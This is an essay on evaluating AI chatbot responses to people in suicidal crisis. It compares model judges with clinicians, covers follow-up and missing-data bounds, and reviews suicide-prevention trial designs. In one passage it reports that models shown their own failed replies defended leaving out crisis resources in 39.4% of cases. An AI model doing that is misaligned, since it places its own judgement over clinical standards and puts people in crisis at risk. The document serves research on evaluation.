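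Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone whose employer has cheated them, for example, may need to hear that the employer was wrong. The study graded only first replies to Reddit posts and didn't measure what happened to people who read them, so a high Endorse score is only a reason to examine a reply more closely.

### What a model judge can and can't establish

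The two model judges agreed with the trained annotators more closely than the lay raters did. On endorsement, the judges' agreement with the annotators' average was 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

A likely reason is that the judges applied a long set of definitions and examples that separates accepting a feeling from accepting a factual claim. Most people don't make that distinction when they read a kind message. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) note that paid online raters tend not to read complex guidelines, and that lay people often miss the finer points of empathic communication. In their study of 200 supportive conversations, a model judge agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other,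 and better than lay raters did. The model was reliable mainly on the questions where the experts were also reliable.

It is tempting to conclude that the judges in Chi and colleagues' study were better than the trained annotators, whose agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40. But an average of two people contains less individual error than either person's own ratings, so it is easier to agree with. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation *r*, a third annotator as good as the first two should agree with their average at about:

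*r* / √((1 + *r*) / 2)

For *r* = 0.40, this gives 0.48, which is closer to the judges' scores. The annotators graded only 60 replies, and the confidence interval for their agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. At the top of that range, a third annotator would score 0.71, higher than both judges.

Judges also differ in how generous they are. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that model judges' ratings of mental health replies broadly tracked human ratings but were systematically higher. When Rein and colleagues graded the same replies with three different judges, scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. Model judges are therefore more reliable for comparing chatbots than for giving any one of them an absolute score.

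Agreement with experts shows that an AI judge applies the experts' standard, but not that the standard is correct, because a judge that copied all their mistakes would score perfectly. AI judges may also overlook the same problems as the models they grade, since developers build both in similar ways.

### How far experts agree

Experts don't always share a standard that a judge could copy. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about almost any other kind.

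Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists followed different philosophies. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried about safe replies so cold "that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again". The third wanted the AI to respect cultural differences and to state outright that it was not a professional. On the scale for such boundaries, this psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave 163 a 2, so averaging their two scores gives a 3 that neither of them chose.

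The clinicians who graded DistressBench replies agreed much more than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did, with a kappa of 0.64, largely because they answered narrower questions. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply contained a disclaimer, for example, while the psychiatrists disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters. When the DistressBench clinicians rated whether whole replies were safe, their kappa fell to about 0.03, and it was about 0.05 for whether they would send the reply themselves. Breaking a judgement into small factual questions makes the grades more consistent, but it doesn't show whether the reply is good overall. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't send, which is a small difference for a score meant to measure quality.

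### Checking criteria against what happened later

None of these evaluations checked its criteria against what later happened to a person. Simulated users have no later outcomes to measure, and the people who wrote the Reddit posts never saw GPT-5.6's replies. Transluce describes half of its 14 behaviours as clinically validated, with a well understood effect on people in crisis, but that knowledge comes from elsewhere and Transluce's own test couldn't confirm it. Rein and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm.

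Some studies of human helpers come closer to measuring the outcome. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle had researchers listen to 617 calls from suicidal people and sort what the helpers said into 20 categories. The researchers also recorded whether callers became less depressed (14% of calls) or less urgently suicidal (27%), and whether the caller and helper reached an agreement (68%). Follow-up data indicated that callers kept over 54% of those agreements. This measures something callers did after hanging up, but not whether they survived the year. The randomised trial of counsellor training by Gould's team is stronger evidence that the helper's conduct matters, but its observers assessed only the calls themselves.

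Transcripts of real conversations also show how the person responded. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) used a model judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well conversations between crisis counsellors and people texting them ended. The judge gave a score of 3 or lower to 94% of the conversations in which the texter disengaged. This is a useful test of the judge, but a texter who leaves politely may be in as much danger as one who stops replying.

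The hotline referral shows why the missing check matters. It is among the easiest things to grade, since the number is either in the reply or not, and clinicians agreed about resources more reliably than about anything else on DistressBench once kappa had removed the effect of chance. But a phone number helps Ana only if she uses it and the call does her some good:

benefit of referring = chance that the AI refers her × chance that she then makes contact × benefit of the contact

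Grading a transcript measures the first term. The second term, how many people act on a referral, requires follow-up, and the third requires a comparison with people who didn't make contact.

Suppose one chatbot gives a crisis line's number in 95% of crisis conversations, and 4% of the people who see it call. Another gives the number in 70%, but also asks what makes calling difficult and helps the person plan what to say, and 10% of those who see the number call. Per 1,000 people, the first chatbot leads to 38 calls and the second to 70. A grader who counts referrals would score the first 25 percentage points higher. Adding a criterion for discussing obstacles would fix the grading in this example, but evaluators would only know to add it if someone had found out who called.

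### Expert standards in the meantime

A clinician might reply that providers can't wait for perfect data because people are already talking to chatbots, and that expert standards are the best guide available. This is clearly right for the worst failures. We don't need a two-year study to know that a chatbot shouldn't help someone prepare for suicide or answer a frightened person with silence, and no ethics committee would allow the trial. Grading can also find these failures before a model reaches the public, which outcome measures can't do.

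The reply is weaker for questions that competent people disagree about, such as how hard to press someone to call a crisis line. Experts had good reasons to suppress skipped heartbeats and to debrief accident victims, but trials found that both could do harm. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Knowing who is in danger is a different skill from knowing how to help them, but the result is a reason to be modest about both.

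The models' low scores may sometimes reflect a similar difference of opinion. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own failed replies, each beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion. In failures that made up 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when shown the criterion, but did not judge that reply better without it. When the failed reply had left out resources, the model's explanation explicitly defended the omission 39.4% of the time. The models may still be wrong, and may prefer the failed replies because they are in their own style, but adding model judges or averaging more clinicians' judgments won't settle whether the models or the clinicians are right.

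A provider can act on expert standards and still test the disputed ones. It could require every version of its model to pass the criteria for serious failures, then randomly assign users to one of two passing versions. One version would repeat the crisis line's number in every reply, and the other would give it once and ask what would make calling easier. The transcripts would show that each version did as instructed, but the provider would have to ask users afterwards to learn which version got more of them to call.

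## Follow-up contact, return visits and referrals

Two days after the conversation, the provider could message Ana to ask how she is and whether she rang the crisis line. It could also watch for her next visit, or try to find out whether she saw a doctor. These signals are closer to the outcomes people care about than a transcript is. But the same signal, or the lack of one, can follow either a good outcome or a bad one.

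| What the provider sees | Good outcome behind it | Bad outcome behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana answers the message | She feels better and is glad to say so | She is still in crisis and hopes for help |
| Ana doesn't answer | She has recovered and wants to forget that night | She has attempted suicide, or is too depressed to look at her phone |
| Ana comes back to the chatbot | She now asks for help before things get so bad | She has nobody else to talk to |
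| Ana doesn't come back | She is talking to her sister again | She found the chatbot useless, or has died |
| Ana uses a referral | She starts a treatment that works | She has got worse and needs emergency care |
| Ana doesn't use a referral | Her own doctor is already helping | She has given up on getting help |

A reply or a return visit does at least show that Ana is alive, provided nobody else is using her account.

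### Who answers a follow-up call

Researchers in the United States have phoned crisis line callers two or three weeks after their calls to ask how they were. The earliest large studies covered calls to eight centres between March 2003 and July 2004, in the network that preceded the Lifeline. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues followed up 380 of 1,085 suicidal callers (35.0%) (*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, 2007). Kalafat, Gould and colleagues followed up 801 of 1,617 callers in crisis but not classed as suicidal (49.5%) (*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, 2007).

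These percentages exclude callers whom the counsellors didn't assess during the original call. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) reports that counsellors assessed only 52.3% of eligible callers. The most common reason for skipping someone was a busy line (32%), but in 26.5% of cases the reason was that the caller's suicide risk was too high. The researchers followed up about 23% of all eligible callers.

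Leaving out the callers in most danger removed the people whose outcomes matter most, but it was reasonable, because a counsellor trying to keep someone alive shouldn't stop to read out a questionnaire. Callers also had to consent to the later call, and the suicidal callers whom the researchers followed up had been at lower risk than the rest. Of the 380, 7.4% had made suicide plans since their call and 2.9% had attempted suicide. The rates for all suicidal callers were probably higher.

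Follow-up can still uncover what a record of the call would miss. Of the 801 callers classed as not suicidal, 94 had suicidal thoughts afterwards. When interviewers asked, 52 of these 94 said they were already having such thoughts when they rang, and 17 of the 52 had not told the counsellor.

What providers learn from follow-up also depends on what the interviewer asks. For the 2025 study by Gould and colleagues, counsellors asked 1,169 suicidal callers whether researchers could contact them, and 900 agreed. The researchers chose 642 of these, ruled out 22 as ineligible, and interviewed 437 of the remaining 620. Of those interviewed, 97.7% said the call had helped them, but 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since. A provider that asked only whether the conversation had helped would not learn that these thoughts had returned.

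People's opinion of a past conversation may also depend on how they feel when asked. In *Predictors of caller feedback evaluations following crisis and suicide hotline calls*, Millstein studied 1,059 callers and found that their ratings of the call two weeks later were related to their psychological state during and after it. Ana might rate the same conversation lower if asked during a bad week than during a good one.

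### When the silent users are the ones doing badly

If people who are doing worse are harder to reach, whether an answer is missing depends on the outcome the researcher wants to measure. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random."

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, studied 2,000 young people who called a Beijing hotline in 2017 and 2018 and whom its operators judged to be at high risk. The operators scheduled six follow-up calls to each person over the next year and tried up to three times on the day of each call. Even with this unusually good follow-up, they never reached 344 people (17.2%). Of the 1,656 they reached at least once, 271 had attempted suicide and seven had died by suicide, a total of 278 people (16.8%).

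Let *r* be the share of people reached, *p* the rate of suicidal acts among them, and *q* the unknown rate among everyone else. Then:

true rate = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

If none of the 344 missing callers had a suicidal act, the rate for all 2,000 was 278/2,000, or 13.9%. If all of them did, it was 622/2,000, or 31.1%. These bounds require no assumption about why people didn't answer.

The missing callers had more often reported high suicidal intent during the original call, so their rate was probably above 16.8%. If it was twice that, the overall rate was 19.7%. The researchers could adjust for this difference by giving more weight to the high-intent callers they reached. The adjustment wouldn't account for someone who sounded calm on the phone and stopped answering because of something that happened a week later.

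Even 31.1% is too low for a strict upper bound, because some callers who were reached at least once were not followed for a full year. The 1,656 callers were observed for a total of 8,045 months, an average of just under five months each. That could cover a full year for at most 670 people, so the operators must have lost track of at least 708 of the 1,378 callers with no known suicidal act before the year was up. If all of those later had one, the rate would be at least 66.5%. This is very unlikely, especially as 60% of the recorded first attempts came within a month of the call. However, later attempts would also look rarer because fewer people were still answering the phone.

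If everyone reached is followed for the whole period, the gap between the bounds is 1 − *r*, the share of people who were not reached. The gap is 65 percentage points for the suicidal callers in the 2003–2004 study. It would be about 91 points for a Quebec study, mentioned by Hoffberg and colleagues, that had follow-up data for 8.7% of its callers.

An AI service that relies on messages could easily do worse. Suppose a provider messages 10,000 users, 500 reply, and 15 of those (3%) report a suicide attempt. The true rate among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.15% to 95.15%, because the outcomes of the other 9,500 are unknown. Messaging a million users wouldn't narrow the range if only 5% replied.

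Comparing two versions of a model is harder still, because each version has its own silent users. If the provider reaches the same share *r* of both groups, the bounds show which version has the higher rate only when:

*r* × (difference in rates among those reached) > 1 − *r*

To confirm a difference of five percentage points between two versions, the provider would have to reach more than 95% of users. Assigning users at random doesn't solve this, because desperate users may be more likely to ignore messages from one version than from the other.

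Pursuing a few of the silent users would help more than messaging more people. The provider could pick 200 of the 9,500 at random and keep contacting them, in ways they had agreed to, until 150 had answered. Outcomes would then be unknown for only a quarter of the silent group, and the gap would shrink from 95 points to about 24, plus some sampling error.

### Return visits

The provider can count return visits without surveying users. Technology companies usually want high retention, which is the share of users who come back after a given time. Crisis lines are less sure that high retention is good, because they generally intend to help with one crisis at a time.

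Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, analysed 411,725 calls from 98,174 callers to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline. They defined frequent callers as people who called at a rate of at least 20 times a month for more than a week. These people were 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls. They called about 95 times each over 18 months, while everyone else called fewer than two times on average.

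When use is this uneven, an average over conversations mostly describes a few people. Suppose frequent callers are satisfied with 90% of their calls and other callers with 50%. Then 74% of calls are satisfactory, but the average caller is satisfied only about 51% of the time. An AI provider that reports results only per conversation could miss this difference, so it should also report them per person.

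The researchers also surveyed 69 frequent callers. When asked what had prompted their latest call, 86% said they regularly called to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. Interviews with 19 of them suggested that some called out of habit and couldn't resist the urge, some wanted support with constant stress, and others called when a particular event upset them. A call log would show little difference between these callers.

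Pirkis and colleagues stress that frequent callers are not "time wasters", since many have serious mental and physical illnesses. But they concluded that anonymous, unlimited access was reinforcing frequent calling without meeting the callers' needs. They proposed giving each frequent caller a dedicated, specially trained worker and set times to call, but had not yet tested this.

A chatbot is even easier to reach than a helpline. Frequent callers can prevent other people from getting through to Lifeline, which answered 83% of its crisis calls in 2014. If Ana talks to an AI every night, nobody else has to wait, so the main concern is how the habit affects her. A company that earns more from heavy users also has less reason than a charity to discourage the habit.

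Retention is especially hard to interpret for a general-purpose chatbot. Ana may come back for help with a job application, which would be encouraging, but in a simple count that visit would look the same as another night of despair. The provider would learn more by counting only the visits in which she is in distress, and checking whether they become rarer and whether she mentions other people. If she writes every night and mentions nobody, that is concerning, but the provider still couldn't tell whether the chatbot was isolating her or was the only company she had.

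### Referrals

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) studied how often callers act on a referral by interviewing 654 callers about two weeks after Lifeline counsellors had referred them to further help. These callers were 52.5% of those known to be eligible.

Overall, 41.9% had followed through with a referral. The rate was 66.7% for callers whom counsellors had sent back to a current or earlier mental health provider, and 15.8% for those sent to a new one. Among callers with a mental health referral, 76.7% of those already in treatment used a mental health service after the call, compared with 26.1% of those who weren't.

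Prior treatment is therefore a confounder, meaning that it can create a difference between two services that isn't due to how well they refer people. Suppose two chatbots refer people equally well, but 80% of one's users are already in treatment and 20% of the other's are. At the Lifeline rates, 67% of the first chatbot's users would go on to see a professional, compared with 36% of the second's. A provider should at least report separate results for users who were already in treatment and those who weren't, and it learns more from the second group.

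Tracking a single referral also misses people who find help elsewhere. Nearly a third of the callers who used a mental health service after a mental health referral chose a different service from the one the counsellor had suggested. A provider that counted clicks on its links would miss such people.

Among callers who hadn't used a service, 53% gave reasons such as thinking the problem would pass or that they could handle it alone. About a third mentioned money, and nearly as many mentioned stigma, distrust or bad experiences with mental health services. A chatbot might be able to talk through some of these beliefs, but it can't provide health insurance to someone who lacks it.

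Using medical records avoids the problem of people not answering follow-up calls. *Veterans Crisis Line Call Outcomes* (Britton, Karras and colleagues, 2023) linked the call records of 599 US veterans to their medical records. In the month after the call, 85% had contact with health care and 79% with behavioural health care, which covers mental health and addiction. The odds of contact with health care were about six times as high as in the month before, and days of care nearly doubled to 4.82.

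The 85% figure doesn't show that veterans are twice as likely as other callers to act on a referral, because it counts any contact with health care and covers only people with records to link. Hoffberg and colleagues report that 91% of the veterans in an earlier study of the same crisis line had already used the veterans' health system in the previous five years. The comparison with the month before also can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of the crisis, since whatever made a veteran call could have sent them to a doctor anyway. Contact isn't always a good outcome either, because a hospital admission after a suicide attempt also counts.

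People in treatment don't necessarily do better afterwards, either. In the 2025 interviews by Gould and colleagues, 50.3% of callers who were in treatment when they called had suicidal thoughts again, compared with 32.6% of other callers. The most likely explanation is that people with more severe and lasting problems are more likely to be in treatment, a distortion known as confounding by indication. Callers who received a mental health referral during the call were about as likely to have suicidal thoughts again as those who didn't.

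### Follow-up as treatment

A message asking how Ana is might itself make her feel better. US crisis lines offer follow-up mainly for this reason. 988 Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2023) requires centres to offer it to everyone who reports having had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. A counsellor should make the first follow-up call one to three days later, ask about the person's safety, go over the person's safety plan and help them find services.

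*Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues) evaluated this kind of care using data on 550 callers from six centres. Of the callers interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe, according to SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017). Those who received more calls were more likely to report these benefits, but this doesn't show that extra calls help, because people who find the calls useful have more reason to keep answering them. Randomised trials of caring letters (short supportive notes to former patients) are a better test of whether contact prevents suicide.

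If follow-up works, it changes the outcome that the researchers want to measure. In Beijing, operators intervened again if they found during a follow-up call that someone was still at high risk. The rate of 16.8% therefore describes young people who had a hotline call and then up to six more contacts, and it might have been higher after the first call alone. A provider that checks on a sample of users learns how people do after a conversation and a check-in, but most of its users get only the conversation.

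Check-ins can also hide part of the difference between two models. Suppose that, without a check-in, 40 of every 1,000 users of an old model have a bad outcome, compared with 30 of every 1,000 users of a new one, and that a check-in prevents half of these outcomes. Among users who get the check-in, the rates are 20 and 15 per 1,000, so the new model's advantage is 5 per 1,000 instead of 10.

One solution is to choose at random who gets an early check-in, then ask everyone the same questions after three months. The users who weren't checked on would show how people do without that contact, at least among those who answer. But even the final interview can't only measure outcomes, because interviewers must act if someone is in danger. When Gould's interviewers found that someone had current suicide plans, they reconnected that person to the crisis centre, as they should have.

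### Consent and trust

It would be a mistake for the provider to email Ana without asking her first, even though it probably has her address and might get more data that way. Ana may have told the chatbot things she has told nobody else, and a message on her locked phone could reveal them to whoever picks it up. The 988 Lifeline guidance tells counsellors to get consent, and recommends asking whether they may leave a voicemail and what to do if someone else in the household answers. It also advises against using email for follow-up, partly because of privacy.

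The timing of the request matters too. In the Lifeline studies, counsellors asked callers about research interviews only at the end of the call, once they had finished helping. If an AI asked for Ana's phone number just after she mentioned suicide, she might suspect it was about to send the police.

A follow-up policy can also affect people who never receive a message. If users learn that mentioning suicide leads to a message the next day, some may stop mentioning it, just as fear of being held in hospital keeps some people from calling helplines.

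Suppose 1,000 suicidal users confide in a chatbot each week, and a new follow-up policy makes 100 of them hide that they are suicidal. Of the other 900, 200 agree to a check-in. The provider learns how those 200 are doing, but the chatbot now responds to the 100 without any indication that they are at risk.

The provider could reduce this loss by asking only at the end of a conversation, making it easy to refuse, and telling users who will read their reply and whether it could lead to a call to emergency services. Some users would refuse once they knew this, which would widen the bounds on the provider's results.

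## How suicide-prevention trials handle rare outcomes

At best, check-ins show how users are doing after a conversation. To learn whether the conversation changed anything, researchers need a comparison group, and the fairest way to form one is to assign people at random. Suicide researchers have run randomised trials like this for decades. But suicide is rare even among people at high risk, so a trial of ordinary size often has too few suicides to show whether a treatment prevents them.

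### How many people a trial needs

Before a trial starts, statisticians calculate how many people it needs. They choose a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. They also choose the power, often 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. If *p*₁ is the risk without the treatment and *p*₂ the risk with it, the number of people needed in each group is about:

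*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Among US veterans, the risk of suicide in the year after a crisis call is 0.298%. A treatment that prevented a quarter of those deaths would lower it to 0.2235%, so:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.005201 / 0.000745² ≈ 73,500

In the general population, where about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, the same calculation gives almost 1.6 million people per group. Both trials would need to observe about the same number of deaths, roughly 220 in the untreated group and 165 in the treated one, so researchers have to enrol more people when the base rate is lower. Smaller effects also require much larger trials. If the treatment prevented only a tenth of the suicides, the veterans' trial would need about half a million people per group.

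A large AI provider has enough at-risk users for a trial the size of the veterans' trial. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the company could reach that size in about a day, and it could easily assign people at random to two versions of its model. But it doesn't know which of them die. If it learned of only one death in a hundred, it would need a hundred times as many people, more than seven million per group. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if the company were equally likely to learn of a death in either group.

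Researchers who can't enrol hundreds of thousands of people can study people at higher risk or count something more common than death. The table, calculated with the same formula, shows how much this helps.

| Outcome and group | Risk without treatment | Reduction to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year, general population | 0.014% | 25% | 1.6 million |
| Suicide within a year, veterans after a crisis call | 0.298% | 25% | 73,500 |
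| Suicide within 18 months, after a suicide attempt | 3% | 25% | 7,100 |
| Suicide within 18 months, after a suicide attempt | 3% | 67% | 760 |
| Any self-harm within 18 months, outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts | 3.8% | 25% | 5,600 |

### People who have recently attempted suicide

Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues (2008), in *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters*, tested a World Health Organization programme at hospitals in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China with patients who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt. They randomly assigned 945 patients to usual care, which typically meant treating their injuries and sending them home, and 922 to usual care plus a one-hour information session and nine follow-up calls or visits over 18 months.

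The researchers expected the programme to cut the suicide rate from 3% to 1% and calculated that they needed 1,730people in total. This number was enough partly because their patients were at high risk and partly because the expected effect was so large. To detect a 25% reduction in that rate in the same patients, they would have needed over 14,000 people.

The difference in suicides was larger than the researchers had hoped. After 18 months, 18 of the 827 usual-care patients they could trace had died by suicide (2.2%), compared with 2 of the 872 in the programme (0.2%). But with only 20 deaths in total, the estimate is imprecise, and the counts are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

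The researchers also lost track of more patients in usual care (118) than in the programme (50), probably because programme staff stayed in touch with their patients. This difference in follow-up is unlikely to explain the result. Even if none of the 118 had died by suicide, at least six of the 50 (12%) would have to have done so for the result to stop being statistically significant. That would be more than five times the rate in the usual-care group.

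The causes of death are a bigger worry, because the researchers relied on reports from informants, usually relatives, in places where suicide was taboo. More people died from other causes in the programme group (9) than in the usual-care group (4). This could be chance, or families in the programme could have been more reluctant to tell staff they knew that a death was a suicide. Counting deaths from all causes avoids this problem. That difference was smaller, with 22 deaths in the usual-care group and 11 in the programme group, but still significant.

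Patients in the programme were about as likely to attempt suicide again (7.6%) as the others (7.5%). The contacts may have prevented deaths without preventing attempts, or the benefit may look larger than it was because there were so few deaths.

Recruiting people at very high risk also limits whom the results apply to. The researchers assessed 2,973 patients and excluded 1,106, most of whom had left hospital against medical advice. In the communities around the hospitals, up to three-quarters of people who attempted suicide never sought medical treatment. Many people who die by suicide are also not recognised as high risk. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) identified 385 US veterans who died by suicide within a year of a clinician evaluating their risk. For 133 of them, at least one such evaluation had rated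 both short-term and long-term risk as low.

### Caring letters and long follow-up

Trials can also record more deaths by following people for longer, as the psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom did in the best-known trial of caring letters. According to *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (2001), their team contacted 3,005 people a month after they had left hospital, where they had been treated for depression or suicidal feelings. The team randomly assigned the 843 who had refused further care to receive letters or no contact.

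The letters came at least four times a year for five years. They offered no therapy and asked for nothing. The Mental Elf quotes "We hope things are going well for you" as a typical line. Motto and Bostrom report in *Post-Crisis Suicide Prevention Without Therapy* that people who got letters had a lower suicide rate in each of the five years than people who didn't. The two groups' rates converged in the ten years after the letters stopped. Fleischmann's team describes the reduction as significant for at least the first two years.

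This is encouraging, and the benefit faded once the letters stopped, as one would expect if the letters had caused it. But 843 people is very few for a trial that counts suicides. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the risk, Motto and Bostrom would have needed about 47 suicides in the group without letters, or more than one in ten of its members.

Longer follow-up can also hide a temporary benefit. If 10 people in the control group and 5 in the treatment group die in the first two years, and 20 more die in each group over the next decade, the treatment has halved early deaths but reduced deaths over the whole period by only 17%. Participants also become harder to find. Mehlum, Dibaj and colleagues (2026) followed up an impressive 61 of 77 participants in *Adult life outcomes for adolescents 12.4 years after dialectical behavior therapy*, but a fifth were not followed up.

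A much larger study, *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024), found no effect on suicide attempts. The US Department of Veterans Affairs sent the letters to veterans who had contacted its crisis line. The study randomised 102,709 people, but only to decide whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the letters. The choice of signatory made no difference, with 7.6% and 7.4% attempting suicide within a year.

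To learn whether letters were better than no letters, the researchers had to compare 87,926 recipients with veterans who had mostly called before the letters began. Suicide attempts were again almost equally common in the two groups (7.7% and 7.8%). Before adjustment, a smaller share of recipients than non-recipients used outpatient mental health care (71% against 75%), but after adjustment, the letters were linked to a 19% higher rate of starting it. Some adjustment was necessary because the recipients had used less of this care before they called, and many had called during the Covid-19 pandemic. But because the adjustment reversed the direction of the result, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right. Randomly assigning some callers to receive no letters would have avoided this problem.

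The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Motto and Bostrom wrote to people who had refused care, while many of the veterans were already in treatment and none had met the person who signed their letters.

### Pooling small trials

Researchers can also get more outcomes by combining trials. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 randomised trials with 9,552 participants. The treatments ranged from postcards and phone calls to short courses of therapy. Across the 23 trials that reported repeat attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the extra help (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95).

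Most of the individual trials were too small to show this reliably. More than half of the variation between their results was not due to chance, so the average result may not describe any particular treatment well. The researchers also had some concerns about bias in 22 of the trials and judged 7 to be at high risk of bias.

Homan and colleagues did not analyse deaths, and the trials would probably have had too few to detect an effect. If half of the 9,552 people got no extra help and died by suicide at the same rate as the usual-care patients in the WHO trial, about 105 of them would have died, which is half the number needed to detect a reduction of a quarter.

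Attempts to repeat the WHO trial's result have been much smaller than the original. The US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the programme and tested it on 19 patients. Another trial, listed in FindATrial's *Preventing suicide after discharge from community mental health care*, is planned to enrol 120 and will look at suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Neither is large enough to show whether the programme prevents deaths. In France, a larger trial called AlgoS combined crisis cards, phone calls and postcards, but *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* describes its result as inconclusive.

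### A trial that randomised before asking

Researchers can also combine deaths and non-fatal self-harm into a composite outcome and find both in existing records. The psychiatrist Gregory Simon's team did this in one of the largest suicide-prevention trials so far. The team wanted to know whether US health systems should offer online help to all outpatients who report frequent suicidal thoughts.

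Suppose Ana fills in a routine depression questionnaire at her doctor's office and reports having thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day. That week, a computer program finds her answer and randomly assigns her to one of three groups. If she is in the usual-care group, the study team never contacts her. In the other two groups, she gets a message inviting her to join a programme, with reminders and up to two more invitations if she doesn't reply. She can say no at any time. One programme, care management, monitors her risk and helps her keep up with treatment. The other uses videos, exercises and messages from a coach to teach four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who harm themselves, including paced breathing and observing emotions without judging them.

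The computer therefore assigns Ana to the programme before she decides whether to take part. This is a version of a design named after the statistician Marvin Zelen. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, explain that a trial limited to people who had agreed to outreach would not show what happens when a health system offers it to everyone. For the same reason, the researchers count Ana in her assigned group even if she never opens the message.

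Ethics committees had to waive the usual requirement for consent before randomisation, which US rules allow only in research that adds no more than minimal risk. The researchers argued that people in usual care would get the same care as they would have without the study, and that the others would be offered programmes based on effective treatments, which they could decline. They accepted that either programme might do harm, so a statistician compared the groups three times a year. Reviewing each suicide attempt separately would have been pointless, because the researchers expected several hundred and could not tell from a single case whether the study had caused it.

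The composite outcome made the trial feasible. The researchers expected 3.8% of patients in usual care to harm themselves within 18 months, so they planned for 6,500 people per group. This is more than the 5,600 in the table, partly because they were testing two programmes and expected about a quarter of patients to leave the health systems.

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports the results for 18,644 of the 18,882 patients.

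| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Took an active part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Harmed themselves or died by suicide | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Risk over 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) | – | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

(The risk for usual care comes from the Duke Clinical Research Institute. The paper's abstract gives 3.27%, the same as for care management, which doesn't fit the counts.)

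A hazard ratio of 1.29 means that, at any given time, the rate of self-harm was 29% higher among patients offered skills training than among patients in usual care. That is about eight more people per 1,000 harming themselves over 18 months. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so chance may have inflated the difference. But the substantial benefit the researchers were looking for is very unlikely.

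Only 45 of the 540 people with an event died, so the trial provides little evidence about suicide itself. When a trial uses a composite outcome, the common, less serious events largely determine the result. In the WHO trial, where repeat attempts outnumbered suicides by more than six to one, a composite would have hidden most of the difference in deaths.

Health records also contain only the self-harm that clinicians hear about. If a programme encourages people to see a doctor, it can increase the recorded rate even if no more people harm themselves. That probably isn't the whole explanation here, because the estimate was similar for self-harm that led to hospital or death, which is harder to miss (hazard ratio 1.34, 97.5% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.91). Records can arrive three months or more after the event. US hospitals also changed their diagnosis codes soon after the trial began,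 so the researchers had to recheck charts to make sure they were still counting the same thing.

### What uptake and satisfaction would have missed

A health system that judged the two programmes by uptake would have picked skills training, the one with more self-harm. Comparing patients by how long they stayed could also mislead. In both programmes, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute, patients who took part for more than three months harmed themselves less often than those who started and soon dropped out. But patients who actively declined had the lowest risk of all. How patients were doing probably influenced whether they joined and how long they stayed, so the lower rate among those who stayed may not mean that the programme protected them.

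Immediate relief would also have been a misleading measure. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention*, which describes the trial's pilot study, says that the skills videos are also on a public website. In surveys, visitors to that site described having fewer suicidal thoughts and negative emotions during their visit. These visitors had gone looking for help, while the trial's patients got an unexpected invitation, so the videos may have helped one group and not the other. Or the visitors may have felt better briefly without being any safer afterwards.

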